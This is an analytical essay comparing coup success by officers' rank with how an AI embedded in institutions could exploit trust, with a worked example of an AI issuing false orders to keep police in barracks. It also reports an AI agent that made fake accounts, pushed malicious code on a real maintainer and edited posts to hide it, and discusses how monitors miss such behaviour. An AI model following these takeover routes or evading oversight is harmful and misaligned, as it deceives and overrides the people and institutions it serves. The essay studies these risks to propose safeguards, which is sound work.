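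A general about to lose his job has less reason to wait for good odds. Suppose the ruler plans to dismiss or arrest him, so that staying quiet means a loss of *d*. Striking is now better than waiting when *p* is above (*c* − *d*)/(*g* + *c*). With *d* = 2, the general in the example strikes at 0.25 instead of 0.75. He should then fail about three times in four if his success depended on waiting for good odds, but still usually win if it depended on his post, provided that he acts while he holds it.

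The best-known case is Idi Amin's coup in Uganda in January 1971, which succeeded. Zhu describes it as a pre-emptive strike, because President Milton Obote was trying to remove Amin from his military command. General Zúñiga also knew that he was about to be dismissed when he attempted a coup in Bolivia in 2024, but he failed.

Amin's success counts against the view that generals win only because they wait, but Obote was abroad, so Amin had a good opportunity as well as a strong motive. The launch rule predicts Zúñiga's failure, but that failure also fits the view that position decides the outcome, since President Arce replaced Zúñiga in his post during the coup.

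More cases might not settle the question, because rulers also choose when to act. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks why some leaders eliminate rivals who could remove them while others do not. A careful ruler will purge such rivals when they are temporarily weak. Generals who strike to avoid a purge may then fail because the ruler moved against them at a weak moment, rather than because they accepted worse odds than usual.

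A purge can also frighten people it did not target. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a forecasting study, notes that when a dictator eliminates key members of the elite, the rest of the ruling coalition feels more threatened. Capozza says that selective terror protects regimes and indiscriminate terror topples them. The example suggests why. If the ruler punishes only plotters, loyal officers lose nothing by staying quiet. If he punishes people at random, *d* rises for everyone, including officers who would never otherwise have considered a coup.

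The plotters' own threats have a similar effect in Capozza's model. Since the winners of a coup purge the losers, an undecided officer does better to join early than to let others take the risk. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, unless it becomes so bad that officers expect the junta to turn on them next. He adds that purges also harm those who carry them out, and that extreme terror would leave the state worthless, so nobody would attempt a coup.

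### Plots that never reached the record

Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so their data leave out a plot if the police arrest the plotters the night before. This makes planning look less important than it is, because keeping a plot secret is one of a planner's main tasks, and the data omit plotters who failed at it.

Leaving out plots that were caught beforehand could also distort the comparison between ranks. Captains can't sound out colleagues as discreetly as generals can, so the police may catch more of them. If so, counting the missing plots would widen the gap in success rates. But rulers also watch generals more closely, and if more generals are caught, counting those plots would narrow the gap.

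The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies let us estimate how much the gap between elite and combat officers could shrink. If elite officers had led every one of them, and we added them all to the elite failures in CAM, 146 of 472 elite plots would have succeeded, or 31%. Even under this very generous assumption, the elite rate is still slightly above the 29% for combat officers, so known conspiracies can't explain all of the gap. This estimate leaves out plots that the government never discovered, or dealt with by quietly sending a general abroad as an ambassador.

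Baker and colleagues show how much these plots affect the overall rate. Of the 839 coup-years they count, 376 (45%) had a successful coup. They classify 198 coup-years as weak because the coup is listed as conspiratorial in the data, and all 198 failed. These are probably the Cline Center's foiled conspiracies, which are failures by definition. Without them, the success rate would be 59%.

### What the generals attack

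Senior officers aim more than half of their coups at military regimes, about twice the share for junior officers. If such regimes are easier to overthrow, this could explain senior officers' success.

Zhu's figures give little support to this. They combine Powell and Thyne's coups with a list of regime types.

| Regime | Country-years | Coup attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
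|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 638 | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist (one dominant leader) | 1,477 | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant-party | 2,569 | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 1,056 | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 5,303 | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% |
| Other | 322 | 39 | 12.1 | 53.8% |

Military regimes face far more coups than any other named type, but coups against them succeed slightly less often than average. The smallest estimate of the senior officers' advantage is 22 percentage points. If senior officers attacked military regimes about 30 points more often than other plotters did, that difference could produce a 22-point advantage only if coups against military regimes succeeded more than 70 points more often than coups against other governments.

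Zhu must be using a narrower definition of a military regime than Eschenauer-Engler, because half of the senior-officer coups would account for nearly all of the 110. The comparison is therefore only approximate, but it would be misleading only if it obscured a very large difference.

A related problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that elite officers may win partly because they ask for less. Albrecht and colleagues describe coups by leading officers as power struggles within authoritarian elite coalitions. Such a coup may leave most officers' careers untouched, so those officers have little reason to resist it. A captain who wants to abolish the monarchy threatens many more people. Sorting coups by regime type doesn't capture this difference.

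Zhu reads the table as evidence that plotters choose when to strike, because attempt rates vary more than sevenfold while success rates stay near one half, as they would if plotters everywhere waited for similar odds. This is a slight problem for Capozza's rule, though. A failed plotter probably faces a milder punishment in a democracy than under a junta, so the rule would predict lower success rates in democracies.

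### Models of attempts and outcomes

Several researchers have tried to correct for selection statistically. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), Jonathan Powell analysed coups worldwide from 1961 to 2000 with a selection model, which estimates both whether a coup occurs and whether it succeeds. He examined two ways rulers protect themselves. Creating rival armed forces should make plots harder to organise. Giving the army more money and equipment should make soldiers less willing to rebel, but better able to win if they do. Powell found that both methods deterred coups, and that the military's characteristics mattered far more than the economy.

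His argument about money shows why studying only launched coups can mislead. Funding the army generously may stop most plots, but the few that go ahead may succeed more often because the soldiers are better armed. Someone who looked only at those few might conclude that funding the army is dangerous.

Zhu uses a similar method, a double probit, which has one equation for attempts and another for success. The model allows the unmeasured factors that affect attempts to be correlated with those that affect success. Zhu estimates this correlation at 0.709, which would mean that unmeasured factors that encourage attempts also help them succeed. But the *p*-value is 0.445, so the data are also compatible with no correlation.

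Most of the characteristics in Zhu's success equation have no statistically significant effect either. Zhu takes this as support for selection, but a sample of only a few hundred coups and imprecise measurements could produce the same result. A selection model also works best with a variable that affects whether coups are attempted but not whether they succeed. Zhu uses the number of previous coups, which has little effect on attempts. A country's history of coups also probably affects outcomes, since Singh found that coups do worse where earlier ones failed.

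Baker and colleagues go further by building the coordination problem into their statistical model. They use a global game, a coordination game in which each person has a slightly different private estimate of the regime's strength. This small uncertainty leaves one stable outcome instead of several. Each person joins if the chance of success is above 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), where *b* is the benefit of joining a successful coup and *k* the cost of joining a failed one. This is the same threshold as *c*/(*g* + *c*), with *g* for *b* and *c* for *k*.

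In their model, however, the threshold has the opposite effect. With very precise information, a cost of 1 and a benefit of *b*, a coup succeeds if the regime's strength is below *b*/(1 + *b*). A benefit of 1/3, like the general's, gives a cut-off of 0.25, while a benefit of 7/3, like the captain's, gives 0.70. Larger rewards therefore make success more likely, whereas in Capozza's theory they make it less likely. The results differ because Baker and colleagues give the reward to everyone who might join, so a larger one brings in more supporters. In the launch rule, the reward goes to the plotters who decide when to strike, and a larger one makes them less patient, though both effects could exist at once.

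Baker and colleagues also assume that plotters attempt a coup whenever the benefit is positive, however strong the regime is. The plotters in their model never wait for better odds, so it can't be used to test whether real plotters do. Baker and colleagues do find, as Capozza claims, that success rates have stayed fairly stable while attempts have declined.

None of this work compares the success of generals and captains after correcting for selection. That comparison is difficult because a country-year without a coup has no coup leader. Researchers would need to know how many officers of each rank could have attempted a coup but didn't.

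### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would start with plots instead of coups. Researchers would choose countries with open archives and list every plot they could find, including those the police broke up or the plotters abandoned. They would also use old army lists to count the officers in each kind of post who never plotted. For the leader of each plot, they would record his post, his access to the ruler, the troops he had nearby, and any threat to dismiss him. Records of what happened to earlier plotters in the same country would give a rough measure of the risks of plotting.

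They would then have other people score the plans without knowing the results. One team would prepare a file on what each group had arranged by the evening before its coup, leaving out names, ranks, places and anything that revealed the outcome. Several experienced officers would independently score each file on fixed questions, such as whether the plotters knew where the ruler would be and what they would do if a garrison stayed loyal. The researchers would discard any case that a scorer recognised and check how closely the scores agreed. As far as possible, the files should contain only documents written before the coup, because trial records and victors' memoirs would reveal the outcome.

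The most useful cases would be plotters who had to strike before they wanted to, for example because an informer had betrayed them. These plotters did not choose their moment, so patience can't explain their success. Betrayal also warns the government, so the researchers should compare betrayed elite officers only with betrayed combat officers, and the explanations predict different results for that comparison.

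| Comparison | If position decides | If planning and execution decide | If the choice of moment decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and combat officers forced to strike early | Elite officers still win much more often | Elite officers win more often only if they planned or acted better | The gap mostly disappears |
| Elite and combat officers with equally good plans who chose their moment | The gap remains | The gap shrinks, and any remainder reflects execution | The gap remains |
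| Officers in similar posts, with and without a threat of dismissal | Similar success | Similar success if the plans were equally good | Threatened officers fail more often |

The study would not need many forced coups to detect a large effect. If elite officers still succeeded 76% of the time and combat officers 29%, about 20 cases of each would probably be enough. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take nearly 100 of each, and there may not have been that many.

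## An AI inside institutions compared with an AI outside them

An AI system has no rank, but an institution can give it much of what a powerful post gives an officer. A ministry can let it send instructions or choose which reports the minister reads. An AI is embedded if an institution has given it tasks, access or authority that the institution's people routinely act on. An outside AI, however capable, has no recognised role in the institutions it would have to control. Elite officers succeeded in coups much more often than combat officers, which gives some reason to think this difference matters, though some of that gap may come from who chooses to attempt a coup and when.

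### What an AI could hold

A plotter's position has four parts, and an AI could hold some of them without the others.

An AI inside an institution could have authority to issue instructions if the institution delegates it. Ambulance crews, for example, already go where dispatch software sends them, as their employer expects. Such authority is usually narrow, and the people who granted it can withdraw it.

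The expectation that others will comply is separate from formal authority. If officials must write a justification when they overrule a system's recommendation, but not when they follow it, most will follow it most of the time and assume that their colleagues do too. The system then has a great deal of influence that doesn't appear on any organisation chart. In Singh's theory, this expectation of compliance is the part of a position that matters most in a coup.

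An AI could also control the channels through which officials learn what others are doing. Suppose one system delivers a ministry's orders, collects the acknowledgements and summarises the replies. Officials would then learn only from that system whether their colleagues had complied, and it could falsely report to each of them that the rest had. If it posted the false report on a status page that all the officials knew their colleagues read, the report would become common knowledge, as a radio announcement would.

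Finally, an AI could have access to decision-makers. An assistant that reads a minister's papers, keeps her diary and drafts her replies would have information about where she will be and what worries her. Few human aides see that much, and one AI system could work for every minister at once, which no human aide can do.

### Two systems and one ministry

Suppose an interior ministry uses an AI model to draft and route its orders. A second, equally capable copy runs on rented servers and has no role in any institution. Each copy sends twenty police commanders the same false order to keep their units in barracks until further notice.

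A commander who receives the order from the ministry's system sees it in the usual place and form, and he has acted on hundreds like it. He may find it odd, but disobeying a genuine order could end his career, and he assumes that the other nineteen commanders have received the same order and will obey it. Like a battalion commander in a coup from the top, he may never have to choose a side.

The second system is a stranger to him, so his natural response to its message is to ignore it or ring the ministry. Even if he half believes the message, he doesn't know whether anyone else has received it, and he would have to explain himself if only his unit stayed indoors.

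Bayes' rule shows how far apart the two cases are. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Order from the ministry's system | Message from a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such messages that are genuine | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| What the commander notices | Odd content, 20 times likelier in a false order | Convincing detail, 20 times likelier in a genuine order |
| Chance it is genuine, given what he notices | 98% | 17% |

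The commander believed the embedded AI even though it did a poor job, and didn't believe the outside AI even though it did a good one. For the outside AI's message to be as credible as the embedded AI's odd order, it would have to contain evidence about 5,000 times more likely to appear in a genuine order than in a false one. If all twenty commanders reason alike, every unit stays in barracks when the order comes from the embedded AI, and none does when it comes from the outside AI.

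This is the best argument that an AI's position inside an institution matters more than its capability. A more capable AI can write a better message, but its position affects what the reader believes before opening it. An embedded AI also needs less skill, since it doesn't have to break into anything or invent a reason for people to listen. A mediocre system that routes a ministry's orders could therefore be more dangerous than a brilliant one with no institutional role.

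The outside AI could also break into the ministry's system and send its order from there. A capable enough AI can gain an insider's position this way, and how capable it must be depends on how good the ministry's security is. But it would have to stay hidden while it learned which commanders check their orders and what a normal order looks like, both of which the embedded AI learns in the course of its work.

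### The limits of borrowed authority

The commander trusts the ministry's system because it has a long record of sending ordinary orders. That record doesn't include orders to arrest the president, so he would probably call to check if he received one. An embedded AI can therefore count on obedience only for instructions that look routine. Such instructions could still help it, since plotters, as Luttwak stresses, mostly need people to stand aside. But a takeover eventually requires people to do something plainly not routine.

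The system's credibility can also collapse quickly. Suppose the minister says on television that the morning's order was false. If the commanders now think that only half of the system's orders are genuine, an order with the same odd content has a 5% chance of being genuine, down from 98%. They will also doubt the system's next order, and each will know that the others doubt it.

People will obey an AI only while they expect others to obey it too. The same is true of generals, but a general has more to fall back on. After Bolivia's General Zúñiga lost his post, he still had his uniform, his acquaintances and the soldiers standing next to him, though these weren't enough for his coup to succeed. An AI has none of these once administrators revoke its access.

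Revoking the AI's access may be hard, though, and the more an institution depends on the AI, the more the AI's position resembles a general's. If a ministry's staff no longer know how to send orders without the system, switching it off also cuts the minister off from her own police, so officials may hesitate for hours before doing it.

Even then, an AI with access to a general's communications would not have the general's rank. Soldiers accept that a general has a right to command, even when they dislike his orders, but hardly anyone thinks an AI has that right. It can send orders in the minister's name, but once the minister openly contradicts it, every official knows whom to obey. An AI that wanted to rule openly would probably need a human to act as its public leader, much as the officers who carried out Benin's 1967 coup made a more senior man president.

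### Adviser or staff officer

An AI's closest human parallel depends on what the AI does. One that answers a minister's questions is an adviser. An adviser influences decisions but gives no orders, and his influence depends on the trust of a few people, who can always ask someone else. But if the whole cabinet uses the same AI model, a minister who asks a colleague for a second opinion may get the same model's advice again.

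An AI that routes a ministry's orders is much more like a staff officer than like an adviser or a general. A staff officer commands nobody, but he writes and sends orders on a commander's behalf, and people obey them because they believe they are what the commander wants.

The plot against Hitler in July 1944 shows how much a staff officer can do. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was chief of staff to General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the army's reserve forces inside Germany. After Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters, he and his allies sent orders to the military districts by teleprinter, some under Fromm's name, although Fromm had refused to join. Some commanders obeyed for several hours. In Berlin, a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer sealed off the government quarter.

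But commanders could also telephone Hitler's headquarters, where Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told them that Hitler was alive and that the orders were invalid. Goebbels put Remer on the line to Hitler, and Remer turned his troops against the plotters. The telephone was a good safeguard only because Hitler could still answer and confirm his authority. The same calls might have helped the plot if the bomb had killed him.

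### How far embedding has gone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that this figure uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least level 3, where AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

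Anthropic produced these figures itself, with help from Claude, the model it was measuring. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. A generous evaluator could inflate the 26%, but the rise from under 1% is too large for modest errors to explain.

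The figure measures how much work Claude does, which is only loosely related to position. A model that runs most of an experiment has no authority over the researcher who asked for it. A better measure of position would be how many people act on a system's output without checking it, and how often.

Anthropic's figures on oversight come closer to that. Raj reports that around 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) were at work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An online monitor examined every action before it took effect. It blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion agent decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human. The reviewers may well have seen the right 50, but they relied on the monitoring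 system to put those at the top.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has since spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that AI helped mostly as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

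Readers can't fully check this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The reason is fair, but it means that how deeply a company has embedded AI is partly a trade secret, and outsiders would need to know this to judge the company's position.

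Governments and armed forces have been adopting AI too. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders follow a battle and choose targets. That December the US defence department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million people. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement, though he remained legally responsible for it.

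Diella and Maven roughly illustrate the difference between rank and position. Diella has a minister's title, but nobody in the Albanian government has to fear it. Officers may come to depend on Maven's picture of the battlefield even though Maven has no title, and each may assume that the others are looking at the same picture. How much of a position this gives Maven depends on how often the officers question what they see.

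### An outside agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent with no standing in a software project invented several people to help get its code accepted. The agent was part of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of the test. In ten of them an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

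*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. After its permitted attempts failed, it noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might download software from, and picked one whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

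The agent submitted a malicious change to the project's code. Changes need a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the maintainers and set up fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. When its submission was challenged in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

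The agent had no authority over the project and no more access to the maintainer than any stranger. It tried to make up for this by using the fake accounts to suggest that other people wanted the change. Coup plotters bluff in a similar way. But the decision was the maintainer's to make, and unlike an undecided colonel, the maintainer lost nothing by disappointing a few strangers.

One refusal is weak evidence that outsiders usually fail. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent was also trying to complete its test, not to gain power, and its instructions wrongly described the intended route as off limits. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs an agent with correct instructions did the same.

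The agents did build a channel of their own. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. So an AI without a role among humans may still acquire one among other AIs, though in this case this didn't help any of the agents get past the maintainer.

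A more patient outsider has succeeded where Mythos 5 failed. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the original maintainer was too slow, and he eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan used that position to release a version with a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance before most systems had installed it.

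The two cases are consistent with the view that position matters more than cleverness at the moment of attack, since the back door got in only after Jia Tan became a maintainer. But they also show that a capable outsider can earn such a position, so checking who holds authority today does little to identify who is working towards it.

### Limiting authority as well as capability

If position matters as much as the coup record suggests, testing a model's capabilities covers only part of the risk. The two copies of the model in the ministry example would get identical scores on any such test, but only one could keep the police in barracks. The ministry should therefore treat how much authority to delegate as a separate decision from how capable a model to buy.

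An institution could let the AI draft every order but require a named official to send any that moves armed units, changes who commands them or cuts their communications. It could use separate systems to deliver orders and collect acknowledgements, so that no single system controls what everyone believes about everyone else. It could make each delegated power expire unless someone renews it. After its own incident, AISI similarly concluded that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

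These rules slow work down, and they can become less effective over time. An official who has to approve 300 orders a day will soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require human approval only for the few kinds of order that a takeover would need, and to accept that an AI could still do some damage with the rest.

Commanders also need a way to check orders that doesn't rely on the system that sent them. If each of *n* recipients independently checks a suspicious order with probability *v*, the chance that nobody checks is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With enough recipients, someone will probably check even if each recipient rarely does. For twenty commanders who each check 5% of the time, the chance that nobody checks is 36%. If they each check 20% of the time, it falls to about 1%.

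The formula fails if the checks aren't independent. If all twenty commanders ask the ministry's AI assistant whether an order is genuine, they have made only one check, and perhaps none if the assistant wrote the order. A commander who discovers a false order must also be able to warn the others quickly, preferably in public, so that each of them knows the rest have heard. A telephone list on paper and a duty officer who knows the commanders' voices would meet most of this need. Since AI can now imitate voices, the commander should make the call himself, to a number he already has.

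AISI's follow-up experiments are another reason not to rely on a system's own answers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the incident in simulation from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

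With more evidence in the summary, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often. With 16 edits, it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. For some of those models, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question.

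These were simulations of one unusual incident, and an instruction in a summary probably carries less weight than one from a user. Even so, such a system could correctly tell an official whether an order was proper and still carry out an improper order. Reading the system's reasoning may not help much either. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

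### Counterbalancing and its costs

Political scientists use the term counterbalancing for rulers setting up rival armed forces to guard against coups. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) studied counterbalancing using data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies. She found that it makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it makes it harder for plotters to coordinate different forces.

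However, counterbalancing doesn't seem to prevent coup attempts. De Bruin found that it is not associated with fewer attempts, according to a summary from Hamilton College, where she teaches. Jonathan Powell had found that it did deter coups, so the evidence conflicts. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) sides with De Bruin, but would have liked to see whether her results on coup success change with other measures of counterbalancing.

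Counterbalancing can even provoke coups. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) argues that regular soldiers resent the new forces and may rebel because of them, and concludes that the strategy is risky and may weaken regimes in the long term. The book draws on a dataset of security forces in 100 countries, according to New Books Network.

Matthews's figures on presidential guards, one kind of counterweight, give a rough idea of how many extra coup attempts a counterweight can provoke before it backfires. On the earlier estimate, a guard lowers a coup's chance of success from 58% to 42%. If resentment of the guard raised the number of attempts by more than about 38%, the ruler would face more successful coups than without it.

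In an institution that uses AI, the equivalent of a counterweight is a separate office or system that can refuse an order. De Bruin's result suggests that splitting the work among several systems is not enough if it only makes coordination harder. Somebody must have both a reason to resist and the means to do so. A human office with its own legal duties and its own channel to the minister has both. A second copy of the same model probably lacks a reason to resist, because whatever led the first copy to send a false order could lead the second to approve it.

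The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* quotes De Bruin's observation that plotters who can coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move any troops and can simply announce that they have taken power. A counterweight is of little use if the plotters have already won it over. An office that is supposed to resist an AI's false orders therefore shouldn't get its information and instructions from that AI.

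The drawbacks would be different. An AI system would not necessarily resent a rival, but the staff who rely on it may resent an office that keeps blocking their work, and may look for ways around it. A body that can stop false orders can also stop genuine ones, which could be disastrous in an emergency. An AI monitor that can block every other system's actions would also hold a powerful position, as General Tchiani's presidential guard did in Niger, so the ministry would have to limit the monitor's authority too.

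## Where the comparison with human coups may fail

In the ministry example, an AI needed human commanders to obey it or stand aside, just as coup plotters do. A real AI might not need their cooperation, or it might plan so much better than any officer that the coup record is a poor guide to what it could do.

### Coups as a model for AI takeover

Some writers on AI already use coups as a model. PromptRiskDB, an online atlas of AI threats, includes a passage that compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 1973, when President Allende could do little to stop the military from turning on him. The passage concludes that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful opponent with different aims, but it also states that humans carried out the whole Chilean coup. One successful case shows that this can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate how often. General Pinochet led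 the coup as the army's commander-in-chief, so it is a better parallel for an embedded AI than for an outside one.

*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Singh's account of coups as coordination games and argues that a rogue AI's simplest strategy would be to convince or manipulate a head of government. The US president already commands the security services, and other people already coordinate around the office, so the AI would not have to build anything itself. The essay compares this to foreign occupation. The Americans governed Japan after 1945 through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy, whereas dismantling the Iraqi state in 2003 produced chaos.

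The essay also criticizes arguments from the coup record, especially the argument that stable democracies are safe because they have rarely had coups. There are few independent cases, because countries in the same period share technology and ideas. The conclusion also depends on which cases one counts. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. The essay calls it a large leap to conclude that countries around 2030 are safe because countries around 1975 were.

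The success rates of generals and captains may not apply to AI either. CAM's 477 coups are a large sample of what officers did between 1950 and 2017, but every plotter was human, and adding more human coups would not resolve this doubt.

### The narrow range of human planning

If all plotters plan about equally well, their record can't show what much better planning would achieve. Similarly, a study of runners aged 24 to 26 would find that age has almost no effect on speed.

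Suppose a coup's prospects depend on the sum of the plotter's scores for position and planning. Among human plotters, position has a standard deviation of 1 and planning 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated. Position then explains 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 92%, of the variance in prospects, and anyone who studied these plotters would correctly conclude that differences in position mattered far more. But a planner ten standard deviations above average would gain 10 × 0.3 = 3 units, as much as a plotter whose position was three standard deviations above average.

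CAM's figures give a rough idea of how much 3 units could raise the odds of success. Those odds were about 3.2 to 1 for elite officers and 0.41 to 1 for combat officers, an eightfold difference. Given how many coups each group led, one unit, or one spread of position, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Three units would multiply them by about 20, which would raise a combat officer's chance of success from 29% to 89%, above the 76% of elite officers.

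The planning spread of 0.3 is invented, because nobody has measured planning quality. The calculation also treats the whole gap in CAM as an effect of position, although some of it may come from who chooses to attempt a coup. The calculation still shows that position could be the main predictor of success in past coups even if a good enough planner could succeed without it.

The calculation also assumes that the tenth spread of planning helps as much as the first, which is doubtful. Good planning mostly prevents mistakes, and plotters who have dealt with the obvious risks have fewer mistakes left to prevent. If planning could add at most 1 unit, the same combat officer would reach only 53%. The coup record doesn't show where the limit lies. Even a very good plan could not have guaranteed the pilots' aim in Morocco in 1972. But a far better planner might have waited for a better opportunity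 or prepared a second attempt in case the first failed.

An AI that worked for every minister at once would also hold a position that no human has held, and past coups are no better a guide to how much that position would help than to how much superhuman planning would. The narrow range of human skill is therefore a good reason not to dismiss planning, but it doesn't show that planning will matter more than position.

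### Replacing soldiers and officials

A plotter who did not need other people would not have to persuade them that he had won. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written at the research institute Forethought, centers its argument on this possibility. Seizing power has always required many people to fight, administer and keep quiet, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

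The argument about AI-enabled coups mainly concerns humans who use AI to seize power. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces his recent work as being about that threat. In an AI takeover, the system would seize power for itself rather than for the people directing it.

Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI model could help a plotter even if the model is just as likely to refuse an illegal order. Suppose he needs ten units to obey, and each human commander independently refuses with a probability of 20%. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose that ten copies of one model command the units, and that the model also has a 20% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so the plotter's chance is about 80%.

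The 11% figure is probably too low, since human commanders also watch one another and tend to move together. The example also suggests a safeguard, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would stop all ten units at once. How the developer trains the model could therefore matter more than the loyalty of any single commander.

However, someone would first have to automate the army, which a head of state can order but a captain or an AI with no role in the government can't. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that in China the main requirement for permanent control is to replace enough subordinates with more obedient AI systems, which the leadership already has ordinary administrative reasons to do. It also argues that people overrate drone armies and other new mechanisms compared with the powers that leaders already hold. If so, a high position would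 become more valuable during automation, because the people at the top would decide whom the new systems obeyed. The beliefs of the remaining officers would matter less only after that.

A human who used AI in this way could also lose control of it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems (those with aims their developers did not intend) to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI did seize power, it would gain the plotter's position without having had to win one of its own. The commenter adds that if the AI instead handed power back to the plotter, this would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it.

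### Persuasion as a route to position

An AI with no position might persuade people to give it one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that AI systems are unusually good at changing minds. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation in which an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each human group moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

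| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

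The AI's advantage seems to come from the quantity of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People also seemed largely unable to tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

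In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

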